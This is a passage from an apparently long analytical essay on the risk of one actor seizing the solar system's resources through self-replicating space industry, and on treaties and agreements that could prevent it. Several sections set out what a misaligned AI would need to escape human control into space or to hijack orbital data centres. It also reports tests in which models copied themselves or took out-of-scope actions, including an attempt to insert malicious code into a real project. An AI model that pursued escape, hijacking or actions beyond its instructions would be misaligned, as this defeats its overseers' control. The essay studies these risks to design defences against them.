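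But the rule compares final positions and leaves out the time it takes to reach them. An attacker must first build its industry, and a 100-tonne seed needs about 30 doublings to match an Earth economy that has grown to its heat limit. For Barten's argument to work, institutions on Earth would have to keep refusing both to expand and to attack while a hostile industry visibly doubled again and again. That is hard to believe if each doubling takes a year and the whole process takes 30.

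This scenario is more plausible if industry doubles every month, because the whole process would then take only two and a half years. A government that wanted to stay out of space could still protect itself if it kept rockets, seeds and weapons ready in advance and watched for the first signs of a build-up. It would need far less than half the Sun's output to do so.

Barten says the same rule applies to knowledge, so defenders must also invent enough to counter whatever an attacker could invent. This might help a defender that stayed on Earth. Jordan Stone suggests in *3 stages of competition for the long term future* that a huge advantage in intelligence on Earth could beat a Dyson swarm.

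### What an escape would take

An AI that wanted to build an industry beyond human reach would need a way to launch machines, hardware that worked without people, an industry that made all its own parts, and enough time before anyone found it.

Software can travel by radio to a computer already in space, but a factory has to go up on a rocket. The AI would have to get the factory built, then control a launch company or get its staff to cooperate. The few rockets that could do the job are sometimes unavailable. Saxena (2026) reports in *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* that a Vulcan rocket failed on 15 November, which could ground Vulcan rockets for months, while Falcon 9 launches from Florida had also paused for at least six weeks. An AI able to arrange all this would already have a great deal of power on Earth, and might find it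 easier to use it there.

The hardware would then have to keep working without repairs. Forethought expects orbital data centres to lose about 9% of their computing capacity a year because nobody can replace failed chips in orbit. Human operators plan to launch replacements, but an AI in hiding couldn't count on getting any.

A misaligned AI would also need higher closure than a company or government would, because fleeing would cut it off completely from Earth's supplies. Even a plant that imported only bare chips from Earth would use about a million tonnes of them over the 30 doublings it would take to match Earth's economy, so the AI would have to make its own chips well before then.

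The AI would have to do all this before anyone attacked it. The heat from its plant could reveal it after about seven doublings, and people who knew that an AI had escaped would be looking for it.

Barten suggests that the AI could protect itself from Earth's weapons by building farther away. Farther from the Sun, though, it would have less sunlight to power its growth. With the collectors in Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury model, an industry at Jupiter's distance from the Sun would take at least about 11 months to double, and one at Neptune's distance would take at least about 31 years. Thinner collectors or nuclear power would shorten these times, but an AI relying on sunlight would have to accept slower growth in exchange for safety.

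Closure, or full manufacturing self-sufficiency, looks like the hardest requirement. An AI might obtain a launch by fraud or persuasion, but nobody has invented such a factory for it to steal, so it would have to invent and test one without people noticing.

That obstacle would disappear if people built such an industry themselves. The AI would then only need to take control of the computers that ran the machines, without launching a rocket. *Space settlement and the time of perils* points out that a misaligned AI could spread between settlements at the speed of light. It quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks that an unaligned artificial general intelligence that affected one planet would probably affect them all. Distance would therefore protect a misaligned AI much more than it would protect people.

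### Could people get there first?

The main reply to Barten's worry is that AI systems under human control could reach space before any hostile one. The researcher Carl Shulman made this case in comments on *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, a 2023 post that Barten published under the name Otto. Barten argued there that making one AI safe isn't enough, because someone else could later build a dangerous one. He saw three ways to prevent that: a pivotal act, lasting regulation of who can run advanced AI, or a world in which defence beats attack. He expected attack to beat defence, so he favoured regulation.

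Shulman thought this expectation was wrong. If people had AI they could trust to do research and run industry and security forces, that AI could claim unowned resources in space and build an industrial base there. Any AI that appeared later would face an "insurmountable" gap in resources, even after it caught up technologically. He added that a society this rich could find its software's weaknesses before an attacker did, block biological weapons with physical barriers and sterilisation, and meet each nuclear weapon with millions of interceptors. He thought the expansion would not violate any country's sovereignty, though some might see it as a breach of the Outer Space Treaty unless countries revised the treaty.

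Barten replied that an AI aligned with people can't build an industry in space until people are ready for it, which might take a long time. He thought most people would be frightened by a machine civilisation more powerful than their own and would want to limit it, however often its makers said it shared human values. He also doubted that an AI powerful enough to take over the world would necessarily be able to build a large industry in space. If it couldn't, dangerous AIs would arrive before the protective industry did.

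Shulman answered that by the time such AI existed, keeping the status quo would no longer be an alternative to expansion. Rapid industrial growth could break mutual assured destruction and let one country safely disarm its rivals, and AI developers could demonstrate this. Governments would have to expand fast unless they and their rivals agreed to hold back and could verify or trust the agreement. If the talks failed, he wrote, "all options would look scary and abrupt."

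The two largely agree that space resources could decide the contest, but disagree about whether people would let an AI collect them. Barten's point about public fear is a good one for democracies in peacetime, but weaker for a government that thinks a rival is about to expand into space, since fear of the rival might outweigh fear of the AI.

A more serious weakness of Shulman's plan, which he acknowledges, is that it fails if the trusted AI is misaligned. He has also remarked that people tend to retrain or replace AI systems that show unwanted goals, which pushes misaligned systems towards having either almost no power or a great deal of it. A system that hid its goals well enough to pass every test might be put in charge of industry in space, and would then have no need to escape.

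The plan could also cause the concentration of power that makes people worry about space. If one country's lead were too large for any future AI to overcome, other countries probably couldn't overcome it either. Several countries could expand together to avoid this, but they would then have to trust one another's AI systems as well as their own.

### What tests of AI systems have found

Tests of AI self-replication examine whether software can copy itself to other computers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks this ability with RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that cover obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), running the copy on another computer, and keeping it running. When AISI introduced RepliBench, it found that none of five leading models posed a credible threat of self-replication, although they succeeded at many of the steps.

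The models have improved quickly since then. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) cites AISI measurements that rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI saw no models spontaneously try to copy themselves in these tests. AI agents have tried to do so in other controlled experiments, but typically only when something specific in the situation prompted them.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, an October 2026 review, calls the evidence on autonomous replication speculative and conflicting. It compares two 2025 studies that point in opposite directions. Neither study showed an AI sustaining itself without human help against a realistic series of obstacles.

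AI systems sometimes exceed their instructions. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that AISI reviewed 122 test runs across seven models and found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off their filters against cyber misuse, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use.

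These results bear on whether an AI could escape its developer's control on Earth, and that danger is growing. They provide almost no evidence about whether it could build a furnace or a chip factory on an asteroid. Testing that would require physical machines, and no laboratory has a self-replicating factory for an AI to run.

### Who controls computers in orbit?

AI models already run in orbit. Forethought reports that China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites and has run Alibaba's Qwen3 language model on them. On 2 October 2026, a SpaceX rocket launched a test satellite for Google (Doyle and Pashankar, 2026, *Orbital data centres risk military attacks as AI drives computing demand*). NVIDIA has designed a computer for SpaceX's million-satellite Starmind network (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*).

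Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (2026) calls SpaceX's planned satellite computing network "almost entirely unbuilt". SpaceX has until November 2040 to complete it. With an average of 175 kilowatts of computing per satellite, the full network would use 175 gigawatts, more than three times the average power draw of all the world's data centres in 2025. An AI that took over the network would have enormous computing capacity but no mines or factories. If nobody replaced the satellites and computing capacity fell by 9% a year, it would drop to about 109 gigawatts after five years.

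The AI would also find it hard to train a much better version of itself in space. Training spreads a calculation over thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results. Current laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second, which is far too little for training, though satellites flying close together might achieve higher rates.

Low orbit is also a poor place to hide, because satellites there are easy to see and vulnerable to missiles, jamming and directed-energy weapons. But shooting them down would be a bad way to stop a hijacked network. Forethought estimates that an anti-satellite weapon costs tens of millions of dollars, while a satellite costs a few million. Destroying a million satellites one at a time would therefore cost at least $10 trillion, and it would fill the orbits with debris. Switching off the computers would be far cheaper, if the operators could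 still do it.

States are legally required to supervise what their companies put in orbit. JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) cites Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, which requires "authorization and continuing supervision". The law firm Jones Walker asks how anyone could verify that a data centre follows the rules when nobody can visit it. Software already makes many of the decisions in orbit, such as the more than 300,000 automatic manoeuvres that SpaceX's satellites perform each year to avoid collisions.

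Orbital data centres are most vulnerable on the ground. Forethought notes that they would have no on-site staff who could steal a model, but that attackers could still target mission control, the stations that send commands, and the suppliers of parts. In 2022, hackers disabled thousands of the satellite company Viasat's modems across Europe through its ground systems. An AI that took over mission control could command the satellites from Earth.

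Operators could guard against this by designing each satellite to cut power to its computers unless it received a fresh coded permission every day. Jamming would rarely trigger the cut-off. Iran's jamming of Starlink in 2026 blocked more than 80% of data packets at its worst. If each attempt to send a permission had an independent 80% chance of failing, the chance of 100 failures in a row would be about two in 10 billion.

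The cut-off would be useless if the hijacker controlled the system that issued the permissions, so someone outside the company, such as a regulator, would have to hold part of the code. Companies would probably resist this, because it would let the regulator switch off their computers in a dispute. Foreign customers might not want to depend on a network that another government could shut down.

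## What rules and agreements could prevent a seizure?

Present law would probably not stop anyone from taking most of the Sun's output. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from appropriating outer space or a celestial body by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". But the treaty has no rule on who owns mined material, and no court or police force to enforce it.

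Jordan Stone points out that every step towards a Dyson swarm already has a legal precedent. American law has let citizens own and sell material from asteroids since 2015, and the Artemis Accords accept mining too. Japan's Hayabusa2 and NASA's OSIRIS-REx brought asteroid samples back to Earth, and few people objected when the two space agencies treated the samples as their own. Companies plan to put large solar collectors in Earth orbit, and NASA's Parker Solar Probe already runs on sunlight while orbiting the Sun. Stone concludes that seizing power by building a swarm is legal today.

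The opposite reading rests on scale. The two missions brought back about 127 grams in total, whereas a thousandth of a swarm, at the thickness Armstrong and Sandberg assumed, would take about 1.6 × 10²⁰ kilograms. A country that caught 90% of the Sun's light would leave almost none for other countries, which looks a lot like appropriation "by means of use". A state couldn't avoid the ban by having a company do this, because the treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. This reading is convincing for a finished swarm but not for a new one, whose collectors might catch no more light than a large solar farm. If the industry grows by doubling, there is no obvious point at which lawful mining becomes appropriation. *How to make the future better* calls it unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the treaty.

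The treaty has other gaps. A state may visit another's installations on the Moon or an asteroid if it opens its own to visitors, but this right doesn't cover collectors that fly freely around the Sun. Any state can also leave the treaty with a year's notice, and in that year an industry that doubled every month would grow 4,096-fold. Under a later treaty, the Moon Agreement of 1979, the natural resources of the solar system are the common heritage of mankind. Fewer than 20 states belong to it, and none of the three countries that have launched people into orbit has joined.

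Clearer law could help even without a court. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, March 2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that other countries would be more likely to step in, while they still could, if a seizure clearly broke international law. They compare expansion into space to the expansion of Russia, which grew 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better weapons, and is still powerful largely because of the land it inherited.

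Governments have been slow to write new rules for space. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Securing Space* (2025) found that no international body can manage even space traffic on its own. Tricco and Leaua, in *AI Space Race Regulations Required*, see little political will for a new treaty. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements by about 2027, but Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Space* (2026) still said governments will need new international frameworks.

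The main proposals differ in who would enforce them and how soon they would have to be in place.

| Proposal | Who would enforce it | When it must be in place | Most likely way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on using resources in the solar system | Rival governments | While rivals can still catch up | The limit takes effect too late |
| Pause on leaving the solar system | Whoever can reach the launchers | Before anyone builds a launcher | The winner of the contest for the Sun ignores it |
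| Shares agreed in advance | The eventual winner, against its own interest | Before anyone knows who will win | The winner breaks its promise |
| US–China settlement | Each side, by threatening to race | Before either side has a large lead | One side's cheating pays off before the other responds |
| Joint project | The partners | Before one country has the technology alone | One partner takes control |
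| Guardian AI on every probe | The guardians | Before the first probe leaves | Whoever writes the rules controls the result |

### Limits inside the solar system

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a ban on owning or using space resources, a requirement for United Nations approval, or simply a widely accepted norm. The limits could take effect only after a specified event, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments might accept delayed limits more easily because they would not have to give up anything now.

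But a trigger set at 1% of the energy people use today would come too late. That is 2 × 10¹¹ watts, which NASA's 100-tonne seed would reach after about 17 doublings. A rival would then have to land 13 million tonnes of plant to match it. If industry doubled every month, the leader would match the whole world's present energy use in less than seven more months. A trigger set at 1% of world output could be reached for the wrong reason, because broad counts of the space economy include satellite television and navigation and already put it at around half a per cent.

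Basing the trigger on the total area of collectors an operator runs would be better. A limit of 0.2 square kilometres would take effect after about five doublings, when a rival could still match the plant with 128 flights.

A limit would also reduce how much the winner could gain. *How to make the future better* estimates that an agreement not to seize unclaimed space resources in the near term would lower the ceiling on industrial growth by a factor of about a billion. Each country would then have less to fear from losing, and governments would have more time to agree on how to divide the resources.

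### A pause on leaving the solar system

MacAskill and Moorhouse also propose an agreement that nobody may send settlement probes beyond the solar system without broad international consent. *How to make the future better* suggests adding a clause on this to any new space law and predicts little resistance. The clause would need an exception for science, since five NASA probes are already on their way out of the solar system.

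The expansion of the universe puts about one part in 5 billion of the reachable volume out of range each year, so a pause of 1,000 years would lose only about one part in 5 million.

Breaking the pause would be hard to hide because the launcher would be so large. Accelerating a one-kilogram probe to 80% of light speed takes at least 6 × 10¹⁶ joules, only as much energy as humanity now uses in about 50 minutes. But the probe has to survive the launch. Electronics built for artillery shells can withstand about 10,000 times Earth's gravity, and at that acceleration a launcher would have to push the probe for about 600 million kilometres, or four times the distance from Earth to the Sun. A tougher probe could be launched over a shorter distance, but building the magnets or lasers would still be a huge project. Other governments would have to act during construction, because a probe launched from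 near the Sun would pass Neptune's orbit in about five hours.

The pause doesn't affect the contest for the Sun. Whoever won that contest might be the only actor able to enforce the pause, and could break it whenever it liked.

### Shares agreed before anyone knows who will lead

The United States and China could agree now that whichever of them gets ahead will respect the other's sovereignty and share what it gains. MacAskill and Moorhouse think both have a reason to sign, because a government would prefer a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything.

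Two rivals can both prefer a guaranteed split of resources to a winner-take-all contest if each extra unit of resources is worth less than the one before. Suppose the value of a share is its square root, so that four times the resources are worth twice as much. If the weaker side has a chance q of winning, it would accept any guaranteed share above q². The stronger side, with a chance of 1 − q, would want at least (1 − q)², which leaves at most 2q − q² for the weaker side.

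| Weaker side's chance of winning | Smallest share it would accept | Largest share its rival would offer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 20% | 4% | 36% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 2% |

The best deal the weaker side can hope for gets worse as the outcome becomes clearer, and once the winner is certain there is nothing left to bargain over. Governments that valued every extra unit of resources equally would also gain nothing from a deal except avoiding a war, but few governments think that way. Even a thousandth of the Sun's output, divided equally among the 8 billion people alive today, would give each person more than twice the energy that everyone on Earth now uses in total.

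The winner would have little reason to keep the promise, which is the commitment problem again. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it is very challenging to make such promises credible, but hope that AI could help. For example, governments could write the deal into the instructions of the AI systems that run each side's industry. Each government would then have to verify that the other's systems followed those instructions, which nobody can yet do reliably.

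The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, has proposed a way to share out space among people. The proposal is a supplement to its *AI 2040*, a plan in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to a critical essay, *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, people would receive claims to space resources and could sell them, perhaps after a waiting period. The supplement also raises the option of releasing the resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on.

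The critic objects that if people can sell their claims, the claims will end up with whoever was rich when AI arrived. In Russia in the 1990s, citizens received vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy. The critic would ban all sales of claims, as many countries ban the sale of organs, and would leave more distant resources to be assigned later by some competition or civic process. A reader replied that people could easily break such a process by cloning themselves, and the critic answered that the rules could count clones as one person.

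Without a ban on sales, one party could gain control by buying the others' shares of space resources. This would break no treaty and might meet no resistance, so the ban matters as much as the initial division. Releasing resources in stages also helps, because nobody can know who will be strongest in a century, but it works only if nobody takes the unreleased resources by force first.

### A settlement between the United States and China

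The two countries have most of the world's launch capacity, so a deal between them would cover most of the actors able to start an industry in space. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains how the two countries would check each other's AI development under *AI 2040*. Chip makers would sell only to licensed customers, and both countries would send auditors. By the plan's estimate, investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips. A deal about self-replicating machines would be easier to start because there are no existing machines to find.

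*How to make the future better* thinks such a deal could hold because the two countries would face the same choice every year. Each could pledge to limit the power stations it builds and go back to racing if the other cheated. We can see how long that threat would work with some illustrative numbers. Suppose a year of restraint by both sides is worth 3 to each, a year of racing by both is worth 1, and racing while the other side holds back is worth 5. If one side cheats for a year, there is a chance z that its head start is decisive and it gets 5 every year from then on. Otherwise both race and it gets 1. If each side values next year at a fraction δ of this year, restraint pays as long as

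z ≤ 1 − 1/(2δ)

With δ at 0.95, the deal holds as long as the chance that a year of cheating is decisive stays below about 47%. If industry doubled every year, a year's head start would only double the cheater's industry, so cheating would seldom be decisive. If industry doubled every month, a year's head start would multiply it by 4,096, and the deal could hold only if each side could detect cheating and respond within weeks.

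One reader of *AI 2040* thinks politicians treat AI and competition with China as separate problems, whereas the plan seems to assume that American leaders will see them as one by 2028. The reader also thinks a government that feared superintelligence would be more likely to take over its AI companies than to leave them in private hands and negotiate. An agreement on space would be even harder to reach, because the leaders would be bargaining over an industry that doesn't exist.

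Deals between two powers also leave others out. *Carving up the future* gives the example of Spain and Portugal, which divided the Americas within 15 months of Columbus's return in 1493, before anyone had mapped them. The people who lived there had no say. Settlement later counted for more than the treaty. France, England and the Netherlands settled there despite it, and Portuguese settlers moved far beyond the agreed line, an expansion Spain accepted in 1750.

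### Joint projects

Governments could also build the industry together. Forethought's model is Intelsat, an American-led project that built the first global communications satellite network from 1964. The United States initially owned about 61% of it. According to *How to make the future better*, the founding agreements were temporary, which helped persuade other countries to join, and permanent ones took effect nine years later. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* doesn't claim that Intelsat is a better model than others, such as the physics laboratory CERN.

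Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that a joint AI project should have a monopoly on developing AGI and also keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. A joint space project might not need a monopoly. If every partner had the designs and ran its own plants, none would have a head start, and none would pull ahead unless it invested more. But if the partners shared a single plant, whoever held its command codes could seize it.

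The partners would also have to share their improvements. A country could still pull ahead by secretly improving its own machines, and one that had doubts about the project could leave with everything it had learned. Leaving is the less serious problem, since a departing partner with the shared designs is only as strong as the others.

### A guardian AI on every probe

Other stars are too far away for Earth to punish violations there, so an agreement would need enforcers already in place. The *AI 2040* space supplement suggests that every probe sent to settle another star carry a "nightwatchman ASI", a superintelligent AI that would stop the colony from taking what belongs to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (August 2026) develops this suggestion into a proposal.

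The guardian would stay more powerful than the settlers. It would watch large factories and any new AI systems, and prevent the settlers from building weapons that could destroy other star systems. Every departing probe would have to carry a copy of the guardian, which would also stop the kind of wasteful races Hanson described. Otherwise the settlers would govern themselves. A vote of all the settled systems could change the guardians' rules, and the guardians could switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect each other.

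These measures would protect an existing division of the stars but wouldn't make it fair. If one government wrote the rules alone, the guardians would permanently enforce whatever division it chose. The rules would also have to be right before the first probe left, so Forethought expects that launches might have to wait while people decided on them.

Using several guardian designs instead of one makes it less likely that every guardian is flawed but more likely that some are, a trade-off that a ruler who depends on AI systems would also face. If ten independent designs each had a 1% chance of a hidden flaw, there would be almost no chance that all were flawed but about a 10% chance that at least one was. A single very reliable design might be best if physics allows a weapon with which one rogue colony could destroy its neighbours. Many designs would be better against a seizure of power, because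 a takeover of every colony would require nearly all the guardians to fail.

Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without a guarantee that the guardians would enforce only their narrow rules, and no one can give that guarantee today.

### Would early rules survive advanced AI?

Rules that governments write now may mean little to whoever controls a superintelligent AI. *On Owning Galaxies* makes this objection to people who expect their shares in AI companies to become ownership of galaxies. It calls that expectation a failure of imagination, because an AI with almost any goals of its own would probably wipe out humanity. A commenter on it agrees that nobody would own anything if the AI were misaligned, but thinks AI might instead keep following its makers' instructions, much as it does now, and then something like property rights could survive.

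Past agreements give mixed evidence about whether such rules would last. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the last major space agreement has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. This is weak evidence, because no country has yet been able to take much in space, so none has had a strong reason to break the agreement. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to develop missile defences based in space. The United States left the treaty in 2002 to build a national missile defence, and is now paying companies to develop orbital interceptors.

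Supporters of early rules reply that new institutions can take years to negotiate, and that superintelligent advisers might not speed this up much because governments still have to agree. They also argue that early choices set precedents, and that officials who have to settle something quickly tend to use whatever drafts already exist. *Carving up the future* gives the example of a Swiss businessman whose book about a battlefield led to the first Geneva Convention.

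These replies show that early work can shape the first agreement after AI arrives, but not that the strongest party would keep to it. A rule is more likely to last if a party would gain little by breaking it, as with a pause on leaving the solar system, or if the machines themselves enforce it.

A lasting rule might be a bad one, so *How to make the future better* proposes that major new laws expire unless lawmakers renew them. Jefferson suggested 19 years. If industry doubled every month, it would double 228 times in 19 years, so tying expiry to growth would make more sense than setting a date. A fixed date has another drawback for a rule against seizure, because the leader would know how long it has to wait.

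### Who would restrain the enforcer?

Any authority able to stop the strongest country from seizing the solar system could also seize it. *How to make the future better* raises the same concern about plans that give one country or project a safe lead in AI, and argues for a lead shared by several companies, by a balanced group of democracies or through a worldwide project.

One way to share control is to divide the command codes among several governments and require a certain number to agree. Suppose seven governments hold codes. Each has a 10% chance of being willing to join a seizure and, separately, a 30% chance of refusing to act against a real one.

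| Governments that must agree | Chance that enough would join a seizure | Chance that too few would act to stop one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.3% | 13% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.02% | 35% |
| 7 of 7 | 1 in 10 million | 92% |

Making the enforcer safer therefore makes it much less useful. Real governments don't decide independently. Allies might join a seizure together or jointly refuse to act, which would make both risks larger than most of the table shows. The arrangement in the last row resembles the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action against itself.

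Rival governments that each kept their own rockets, factories and weapons would avoid the problem of a single enforcer. They could resist a seizure without anyone's permission, but they might also attack an honest mining company by mistake.

### What could work without the leader's consent?

If the leader is a company, its own government can stop it by withholding launch licences or taking it over, whether or not the company agrees. A leading government is harder to restrain because a settlement, a limit or an agreement on shares needs its signature. It has the best reason to sign while it is still unsure that it will win. Guardian AIs need the cooperation of whoever controls the launchers. The pause on leaving the solar system could be enforced against everyone except the winner of the contest for the Sun.

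Other governments can withhold chips from the leading country as long as its industry imports them. *How to make the future better* urges democratic allies of the United States to strengthen their bargaining position by building more of their own advanced chip factories and data centres, so that no single country ends up with all the power.

The others could also run a joint project without the leader. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it led and every other country joined the project, they could put three times as much into space as it could. This would make up for being 1.6 doublings behind, which is about 19 months if industry doubles every year but only seven weeks if it doubles every month. A coalition that large is hard to form, since China and America's allies would have to trust each other with the same machines.

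People inside the leading country could also help prevent a seizure. MacAskill and Moorhouse think nearly all Americans would now agree that no small group should be able to take complete control of their government, but they expect this agreement to weaken as it becomes clearer who stands to gain. AI researchers could together refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. They would have to do it soon, because they will lose most of their influence once AI can do their research.
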